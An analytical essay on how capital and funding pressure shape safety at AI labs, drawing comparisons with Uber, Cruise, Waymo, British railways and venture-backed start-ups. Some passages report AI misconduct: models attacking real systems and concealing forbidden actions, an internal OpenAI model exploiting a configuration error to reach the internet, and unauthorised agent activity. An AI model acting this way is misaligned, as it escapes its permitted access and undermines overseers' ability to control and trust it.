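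Sutskever had concluded that simply scaling up existing language models was bringing diminishing returns, and he wanted a quite different approach, as 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. But a new approach can also need a lot of compute. In July 2026 Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in SSI, and Sutskever said the company now had research worth scaling. SSI expected the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. The deal also gives SSI access to Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems, as Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's SSI*.

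SSI has avoided depending on customers who want new features every few months, but the deal makes it dependent on Nvidia, a supplier with an interest in what it builds and which chips it uses. 余 notes that SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and that Nvidia got rare access to SSI's confidential research. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's computing platforms.

SSI may not remain without a product either. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to present its first AI product. A release would not necessarily mean investors had forced a change of plan, since Sutskever might think the work was ready.

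It is hard to judge what SSI's freedom has done for safety, because the research is secret and outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns safety and how much is a new way to make AI more capable. The economic studies give reason to expect unusual research from such a company, but no reason to expect that the research will be careful. Skipping products also has a drawback, because customers and independent testers find many of a model's faults after its release. A lab that releases nothing until it has built superintelligence would have to find them all itself.

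### Paying for research by machine

Researchers' time has so far limited how quickly a lab can turn money into discoveries. AI that does research could remove much of this limit. Consider a lab whose research output *Q* depends equally on the work of its researchers, *W*, and the compute it uses for experiments, *E*:

*Q* = √(*WE*)

If the lab gets ten times the experimental compute but keeps the same staff, its output rises by a factor of only about 3.2. If AI can do the researchers' work, the lab can also use compute to increase research labor (*W*) tenfold, and output rises by a factor of ten. Extra capital therefore speeds up research far more once AI can replace researchers.

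Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how automated each one was. A model could easily misjudge its own contribution, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

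The effect on speed seems large. METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Competition is thus making it harder for outsiders to check how compute turns into progress.

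AI can work best on research whose results a computer can check. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Much capability research can be checked by computer, because a lab can measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate. So can some safety research, such as finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It is much harder to check automatically whether a model has become honest or has only learned to look honest.

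This could shift research towards capability as labs get richer. One week of data from Anthropic suggests the opposite, since safety made up a larger share of AI-driven research than of research overall, according to IT之家. But AI may have taken on the safety tasks that were easier to check.

Anthropic also considers a future in which AI develops its successors without people and only compute limits the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company is least certain whether alignment can be solved in that case. Wheatley, describing Anthropic's measurements, mentions the risk that AI might also increasingly choose the direction of research. A lab's budget would then determine how much research got done, and people would have less say over what kind.

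The think tank IFP has proposed that policymakers identify in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a lab passed that level, incentives would encourage it to move compute to serving users, developing new applications or making automated research safer. The lab could keep using all the compute it had paid for, which should make the plan easier to accept than a spending cap. The plan would also need a distinction between capability and safety research that labs couldn't easily blur.

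### Which safety research each condition favours

Safety projects have very different needs, so a shortage that stops one can leave another almost unaffected. The table gives predictions based on the evidence so far. Nobody has tested them directly.

| Type of safety work | When a lab is short of cash | When it has cash but is short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and experiments on small models | Cheap, but earns nothing, so it is at risk if the lab cuts staff | Grows easily, because it needs people more than chips |
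| Training and tests that improve the product | Continues, because customers pay for it | Continues, for the same reason |
| Large experiments on the newest models | Mostly unaffordable | Competes with customers and training runs |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Shrinks towards the minimum that customers and regulators accept | Grows with the number of agents, and uses chips that research could use |

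The Superalignment team's shortage of compute fits the third row. Large experiments matter because some problems may appear only in the most capable models. A lab that can't afford to build such a model doesn't create those problems, but it also can't study them unless another lab gives it access.

Having plenty of money does not guarantee that a lab will put more into slow, uncertain safety research, though Krieger and colleagues' results might suggest that it would. Anthropic's interpretability team moved broadly away from such research in the year the company raised most of its capital.

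For years the interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of detail and still does some basic science.

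Lindsey's first reason is that translating a model's internal activity into text is going better than giving a complete account of its mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses tools that do this translation in its monitoring. The second reason is that the need has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did so. Lindsey adds that the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

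Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. The two labs are funded in very different ways, so disappointing results from the older approach are a more plausible explanation for both changes than either lab's finances, although a team can have reasons that it doesn't publish.

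Money may still have had an indirect effect through timing. If abundant capital speeds up AI development, researchers on a five-year programme have to deal with more generations of models before they finish, and safety teams have more urgent problems in the meantime. A lab could then have enough money for long-term safety research but too little time to wait for the results. More funding for the interpretability team wouldn't solve that problem, though slower development might.

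Outside funders may be better placed to continue the older programme of fully explaining neural networks. The two labs have chosen to put less effort into it, so a university grant for this work is unlikely to replace much of their own spending. But the university would probably still depend on the labs for access to models large enough for the results to matter.

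## What happened to safety in other venture-funded industries

Driverless cars are a useful comparison for frontier AI because several companies worked on the same task with different funding. Uber, Cruise and Waymo each spent heavily for years while earning little from driverless rides, hoping to lead a potentially enormous market. Crashes are also hard to hide, so outsiders know more about what went wrong at these companies than about mistakes inside AI labs.

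### Uber's test cars

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. By 2018 the unit had about 1,100 staff and was spending $600 million a year, according to Business Insider, though some sources put the budget closer to $1 billion. But this funding was not secure. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, considered closing the unit, ABC15 reported, citing the New York Times. The unit's leaders planned to impress him with a smooth ride in one of their cars around April 2018.

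In the autumn of 2017 the unit cut the operators in each test car from two to one. In November its product team asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They argued that sudden manoeuvres could cause crashes, but the change also made the ride smoother.

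On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

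The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the unit's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. The unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, although it rarely checked the videos. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that Robbie Miller, a manager, had warned executives by email about safety days before the crash.

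When Uber's self-driving unit made these choices, it had the money to pay for safety but was short of time to show progress. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The unit had 254 operators in Tempe. If each cost $70,000 a year, hiring a second operator for every car would have cost about $18 million, or 3% of a $600 million budget.

Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash. When it resumed, it had two operators in each car, a camera that detected when the driver looked away, and a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. So once safety became the priority, engineers made the necessary changes within about six months.

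Uber's self-driving unit later ran short of money. Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the unit was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. In August 2020 Uber still promised to publish more safety information, according to Laing (2020) in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. That December it handed the unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in the combined company. There is no public sign that the unit cut safety work as its funds shrank. But in late 2019 it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, so it had few opportunities to injure anyone.

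### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and left it largely independent. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and at its height also operated in Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue from 2016 on, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

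On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the staff who briefed regulators that day didn't mention it. They planned to show a 45-second video and answer questions, but poor internet connections probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about the dragging from another agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

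While Cruise was trying to expand in the city, news stories wrongly blamed its car for the first collision, and its leaders were preoccupied with those stories. Giving regulators a full account would have cost almost no money but could have slowed the expansion, so Cruise's large budget did little to encourage openness.

The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead. But Cruise later admitted giving the national road safety agency a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission deserves more weight than the earlier finding because the lawyers were working for Cruise and GM and had not finished reviewing the documents.

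Cruise laid off 24% of its staff in December 2023. The lawyers learned only afterwards about two remote operators who had seen part of the accident. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. The lawyers did not think the missed interviews were essential, but layoffs soon after an accident can make it harder to find out what happened.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money they would need (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The suspension may have contributed to the decision by keeping Cruise's cars off the road, but GM's announcement did not mention safety. The decision shows that a parent company can refuse to keep refinancing a project, despite the soft budget problem.

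### Waymo's long funding

Waymo began as a Google project, and its parent, Alphabet, has supported it for well over a decade. In 2020, Waymo raised $2.25 billion from carmakers and private equity groups. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). This is good evidence that a company with long and secure funding can build a safe product.

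Waymo had secure funding but still repeated a mistake as it expanded onto freeways. Three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco after the company had taken corrective steps over similar incidents in May 2026 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). On November 11, California barred its cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says nobody was hurt. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

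Waymo stopped freeway rides in California because the state ordered it to, then voluntarily stopped them in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A company with only a few months' cash might have found the voluntary stop harder.

### What else differed among the three

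All three projects had a large company behind them, so that backing alone can't explain why Waymo did better. The projects also differed in many ways besides funding.

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's finances | Uber was losing money | GM was an established carmaker | Alphabet was highly profitable |
| Stage | Tests with one operator in the car | Paid rides with no driver | Paid rides with no driver |
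| Experience | About three years | More than 5 million miles | More than 270 million driverless miles |
| State oversight | Arizona required very little | California required a permit | California required a permit |
| Worst outcome described here | A death | A severe injury | Cars in a closed construction zone |

Waymo's cars may be safer mainly because the company started earlier and has driven many more miles. Technology also improved between 2018 and 2026, which would have helped any company still operating. The NTSB found that Arizona's weak oversight contributed to Uber's 2018 crash, so Uber's self-driving unit might have behaved differently in a stricter state.

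Competition is another possible explanation. Uber's unit was far behind its rivals, while Waymo was already the leader in 2020, which under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model would have given it more room to slow down.

The security of funding probably mattered as well as the amount. Uber's unit had hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but its leaders feared losing all of it if they didn't impress one person. Similarly, Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their profit targets. A lab with a huge budget could face similar pressure if its next funding round depended on a single demonstration.

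### British railways and the law of 1889

During the British railway boom of the mid-1840s, investors rushed to buy shares and Parliament approved hundreds of new lines, many of which were never built. Chakravorti notes that the modern prospectus developed in response to the railway manias. It was meant to warn investors about what they could lose. Parliament did not require the most important safety devices for passengers until 1889.

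Three devices mattered most. The block system divides a line into sections and normally allows only one train in each at a time. Interlocking connects signals and points (the movable rails that switch a train between tracks) so that a signalman can't set them to conflict. Continuous brakes work on every carriage, not just on the engine and the guard's van.

Engineers had worked out block signalling by the 1840s, but practical interlocking and continuous brakes came later, so investors in the boom can't be blamed for leaving out all three. Still, some companies had decades to install them and did not. From 1842 government inspectors could delay the opening of a new railway, and from 1871 they could investigate train accidents, according to ORR's *175 years making Britain's railways safer*. They recommended block signalling and continuous brakes, but had no general power to make companies install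 them on existing lines.

In June 1889, a train crew near Armagh, Ireland, divided their train and took the front part ahead. The rear part had inadequate brakes and rolled back downhill into another train. The collision killed 80 people and injured 260, about a third of them children, according to the Petersfield Post's *How an 1873 rail disaster near Guildford helped launch the modern era*.

According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the railway company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles, and none of its engines or carriages had brakes that met the government's requirements. The minister responsible, Michael Hicks Beach, told Parliament that his department recommended a braked vehicle with a guard at the end of every train but couldn't enforce this.

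Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* two months after the disaster. The act let the government order any railway company to install all three safety devices by a deadline. A fatal accident near Guildford in 1873 had not led to such a law, and progress on brakes was slow over the next 16 years, according to the Liphook Herald's *How an 1873 rail disaster near Guildford helped launch the modern era*.

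More money alone probably wouldn't have led railways to install better brakes, because the company would have paid for them while passengers got most of the benefit. Competition is a weaker explanation here than it is for AI labs, since many railways had little direct competition on their routes. The history also doesn't show whether richer railways installed the devices sooner, which would better test the effect of funding.

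### Wansley's argument about large start-ups

The law professor Matthew Wansley argues that the way "unicorns" (private start-ups worth more than $1 billion) raise money makes misconduct more likely and harder to detect. Their number grew from 39 in 2013 to more than 600 by 2021, he writes in *Taming Unicorns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). One of his examples is Theranos, a blood-testing company that gave customers nearly a million results it later had to withdraw or correct.

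Wansley also argues that outsiders have less reason to look for wrongdoing at private companies, because few people can trade their shares. When anyone can trade a company's shares, investors can profit by discovering that it is hiding something and betting that the price will fall. He therefore wants securities law to adapt to private companies. Another law professor, Renée Jones, makes a similar case in a new book, *Untamed Unicorns*. Most start-ups used to go public within four to seven years, according to Legal Talk Network's *We Need to Rein in Silicon Valley Unicorns, Says Law Prof* (2026), but many now stay private and avoid the oversight that comes with a listing.

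The other part is what venture investors want. Suppose a start-up can grow carefully and be worth $1 billion, or cut corners for a 10% chance of being worth $20 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Cutting corners is worth $2 billion on average, so a fund with shares in dozens of start-ups would prefer it. A founder who owns a tenth of just one start-up would give up a certain $100 million for a 10% chance of $2 billion, and might well refuse.

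Broughman and Wansley argue that investors solve this problem with an unwritten bargain. Investors let founders sell some shares early and keep their jobs when the company struggles, and they soften the consequences for founders if it fails. In return, founders take big risks. Customers and the public also bear some of those risks, without compensation.

The strongest reply is that investors have good reason to prevent misconduct even without new laws, because it can cost them money. A start-up that needs new money every year or two has to satisfy new investors, who can examine its records and refuse to invest. A scandal can destroy the value of its shares, and a venture firm known for backing dishonest founders may struggle to raise its next fund.

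Uber's unit gives this reply little support. In 2019, the year after Herzberg's death, SoftBank, Toyota and Denso paid $1 billion for about 14% of the unit. The crash clearly didn't stop the unit from raising money, though investors might have paid more without it, and the unit had already improved its safety practices. Chapman and Hull report that when SoftBank and the venture firm Benchmark later urged Khosrowshahi to reconsider the project, their concerns were its cost and slow progress.

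Reputation can also make investors less strict. In Broughman and Wansley's model, venture firms supervise founders less because they compete for them partly by being known as founder-friendly. Lawsuits may not discipline venture firms much either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) describes a fairly steady level of lawsuits against venture firms, although the types of claim changed greatly. That suggests misconduct may not be the only cause of the lawsuits. If a firm is likely to be sued however it behaves, the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to behave well.

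The reply is more convincing when customers or investors can see the harm quickly. A venture firm has good reason to stop a start-up from inflating its revenue, because the firm could lose its money if the next investor finds out. It has less reason to stop a start-up from taking a small risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Wansley's point about private status fits Cruise only partly, because Cruise belonged to a listed company, GM. Still, investors couldn't bet against Cruise without betting against all of GM. Listing a company can also create new pressure, since Gilje and Wittry found that coal mines became less safe under listed owners. Requiring private companies to publish safety information could therefore be better than pushing them to list.

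### What the famous cases leave out

The failures at Uber and Cruise, and Waymo's freeway incidents, happened while the companies were still receiving money and trying to do more. At Uber and Cruise, a loss of funding ended the projects but did not visibly change how safe they were. The companies changed their practices most after an accident, or after a regulator used its power to stop the cars. This seems at first to conflict with the studies of airlines and hospitals, which mostly link a shortage of money to worse safety.

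Selection bias could explain much of the difference. Suppose 40 well-funded companies each drive 5 million miles and have one serious accident per 10 million miles, while 40 poorly funded companies each drive only 500,000 miles before closing and have one per 5 million. The well-funded companies would have 20 accidents and the poorly funded ones four. Someone who studied only the accidents would find that 83% happened at well-funded companies, even though the poorly funded ones had twice as many serious accidents per mile.

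Investigations create a similar bias. The public learned that Uber's unit had no safety division because the NTSB investigated a fatal crash. Other companies may have had the same weakness without a serious crash, or may have had good safety teams that nobody wrote about. Miller's warning looks damning after the crash, but nobody knows how many managers elsewhere sent similar emails and no crash followed.

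Careful companies that ran out of money are the hardest cases to find. Before the Uber crash, the industry widely treated the number of miles a car drove without human help as a sign of progress. A company that insisted on two operators per car would have driven fewer miles with the same staff, and its investors might have given up on it. It could have closed without hurting anyone and left almost no public record. If there were many such companies, these cases understate how much a shortage of money harms safety, because such a shortage removes careful companies and leaves the market to less careful ones.

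A fairer test would follow every company that had permission to test driverless cars, including those that closed, and compare each company's injuries per mile with its remaining cash. Even that test would provide little evidence about the smallest companies, because in the example above, a poorly funded company would have about a 90% chance of closing before its first serious accident.

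## How labs behaved in lean and flush years

The best-known frontier labs have lasted long enough for outsiders to compare each lab's poorer years with its richer ones, much as Rose compared each airline with itself. The comparison is far rougher for AI because there are only a few labs, they have no public safety record like the airlines' accident reports, and careful labs that ran out of money early are missing here too.

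### OpenAI's shortage of donations

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its backers had committed $1 billion, but by its own account it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2017 its leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Elon Musk, one of the main donors, left in early 2018 after a dispute over who would control a for-profit version of the lab. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, nearly eight times the total donations.

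OpenAI made two unusually cautious choices while it was short of money. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

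Neither choice required much sacrifice from OpenAI. It had no product or customers, so withholding GPT-2 cost it little or no revenue, and its promise to step aside required nothing of it until a rival got close. These choices show that a poor lab can be careful, but not that it would stay careful if it had to give up more.

The shortage of money had larger effects later. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, partly to pay for research. It also now had investors who hoped for a return. Some of the commercial pressure on OpenAI in its flush years therefore came from a decision it made because it was short of money. A simple comparison of lean and flush years would wrongly attribute that pressure to abundant capital.

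### Anthropic's money from FTX

Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also gave large sums to AI safety research. Dario Amodei later said that FTX had received non-voting shares and no board seat.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety*. FTX went bankrupt and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

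The launch of ChatGPT is a more likely reason than FTX's bankruptcy for Anthropic's shift from holding Claude back to releasing it. FTX had already paid for its Anthropic shares, so the bankruptcy took no cash from the lab, and Google invested about $300 million soon afterwards. Anthropic said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up the race. But Anthropic also had a financial motive, because it had no product revenue and its next funding round was uncertain.

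FTX's collapse did more harm to safety research outside the labs than inside them. Its charitable fund had promised grants to many nonprofit researchers, and the fund's staff resigned because they expected that it couldn't pay those grants. Anthropic was safer because FTX had bought shares in it, which the bankruptcy administrators could sell to other investors without asking Anthropic for money. They sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid.

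### Team cuts in the technology downturn

Interest rates rose in 2022, technology shares fell, and several large companies cut the teams that looked for harm in their AI products. The cuts are more informative because the companies' finances were very different.

Twitter was in serious trouble when Elon Musk dismissed about half its staff in November 2022, including nearly all of the team that studied the harms of its algorithms. He had bought the company the month before for $44 billion, partly with about $13 billion of debt that cost it roughly $1 billion a year in interest.

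Microsoft had plenty of money when it cut its ethics and society team. It had earned about $73 billion in its last financial year and was investing a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and shrank to seven in October 2022, and Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023. In a recording Platformer obtained, a vice-president told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for AI and said the number of people doing such work had grown.

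Meta broke up responsibility teams in both a lean year and a flush one. It disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, when its revenue was falling. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, a few weeks after reporting quarterly profits more than double those of a year earlier.

Only Twitter clearly fits the theory that firms cut safety when money is short, and even there the new owner had openly disliked much of the old company's moderation and might have dismissed the team anyway. The wish to release generative AI products quickly better explains what happened at Microsoft, and at Meta in 2023. The teams worked mostly on problems such as bias and privacy, so these cases are only indirect evidence about research on catastrophic risk.

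### Shorter tests in the boom of 2023 to 2025

The labs then raised far more money. Besides Microsoft's investment, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and agreed to a round of up to $40 billion the next spring. In the same period it closed the Superalignment team, which never got the compute OpenAI had pledged. In October 2024 it also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI.

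OpenAI also spent less time testing each model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of safety work. In May 2024 it compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post, and it had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a more capable model that could reason at length.

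OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That is partly convincing. Fitting six months of testing into one week would mean working about 26 times as fast, which software might manage for tests that a computer can mark. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

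Competition can explain the shorter tests even if funding had no effect. When OpenAI was testing GPT-4, no other company sold anything close to it. By 2025 OpenAI had several strong rivals, including Chinese labs. Funding, competition and model ability all increased over the same period, so OpenAI's record alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

Labs also added safeguards during the boom. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. To meet its rules, Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) describes the burden on its operations as reasonable, though a much poorer company might not have found it so.

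### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, twelve days after announcing a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had promised to put stricter safeguards in place whenever a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause development and release if it couldn't do so in time. The 2026 version no longer contains the promise to pause, and it includes an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

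The new version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models is now only a recommendation. The company also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

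Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that tests often can't show whether a model has passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and it concluded that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

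These reasons did not include a shortage of money, and more money would not have removed them. The think tank RAND considers its highest standard for protecting models impossible to meet at present, and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies, which a lab can't simply buy.

Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment for its new safety goals. This would have cost little for a company with so much capital, and it would have protected the safety budget in a later downturn.

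Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because an admission could trigger costly safeguards or a halt. The policy also had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic had therefore begun to loosen the promise well before its record fundraising.

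They still see a loss, because an actual pause by Anthropic would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger, whereas a report that risks are too high would get much less attention. Other labs may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers went further and thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Anthropic's list of versions shows three further revisions by the end of May.

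In February, however, Anthropic also lost federal agencies as customers because it would not let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The company held to that principle while giving up another. Plentiful capital may have made the refusal easier, but it did not make pausing alone more attractive, because Anthropic would still have fallen behind its competitors.

### OpenAI stops training, twice

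In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model training, a step Anthropic had stopped promising to take. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, on the newest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules.

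OpenAI had to move its research to more secure computing environments and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. It also told staff to halt any activity that set off a top-level alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI has since released the model.

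OpenAI described the cost as great. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which OpenAI spends in one to three hours at its 2026 rate. The two-week delay probably cost far more. Two weeks is nearly a tenth of the time that OpenAI's $20 billion autumn round would last, so waiting uses up a larger share of funding at a lab in its position than at a lab with years of cash.

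OpenAI's finances were mixed when it paused frontier model training for two weeks. It had raised $122 billion in March, but between the first and second quarters its revenue had grown only 18%, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some shareholders were disappointed that the company was falling behind Anthropic. The pause shows that labs do not always give in to impatient investors.

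Sceptics quoted in the same article suspected marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily tell in August whether they were right, but later events make the safety explanation more likely. In September an internal research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, and restarted on October 1 after barring internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. METR and another outside safety group, Redwood Research, then found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. The company also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which a lab seeking good publicity would be unlikely to do.

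OpenAI carried out both pauses, each after an incident. It is less clear whether OpenAI has begun the largest run, because KSL's account of the October restart covers the training of frontier models in general. The pauses are evidence that a lab will stop after its models do something alarming, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a forecast of danger.

### September's calls for a slower pace

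In early September, OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Fortune reported that by mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Only a well-funded lab could spend that much per researcher to speed up work it considers dangerous.

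An Anthropic researcher then resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. Amodei published a long essay on slowing down, and the heads of four leading AI companies, including Altman and Musk, endorsed a slower pace. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so they could watch a lab's safety practices from inside. Labs would also agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. The hardest step would be an international "speed limit" on self-improving AI.

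Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other steps depend on other companies or governments. A lab can endorse a general slowdown while continuing at full speed, and both companies had reason to sound responsible, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was seeking private money. But in race models, a sincere lab also has reason to make its own slowdown depend on its rivals'.

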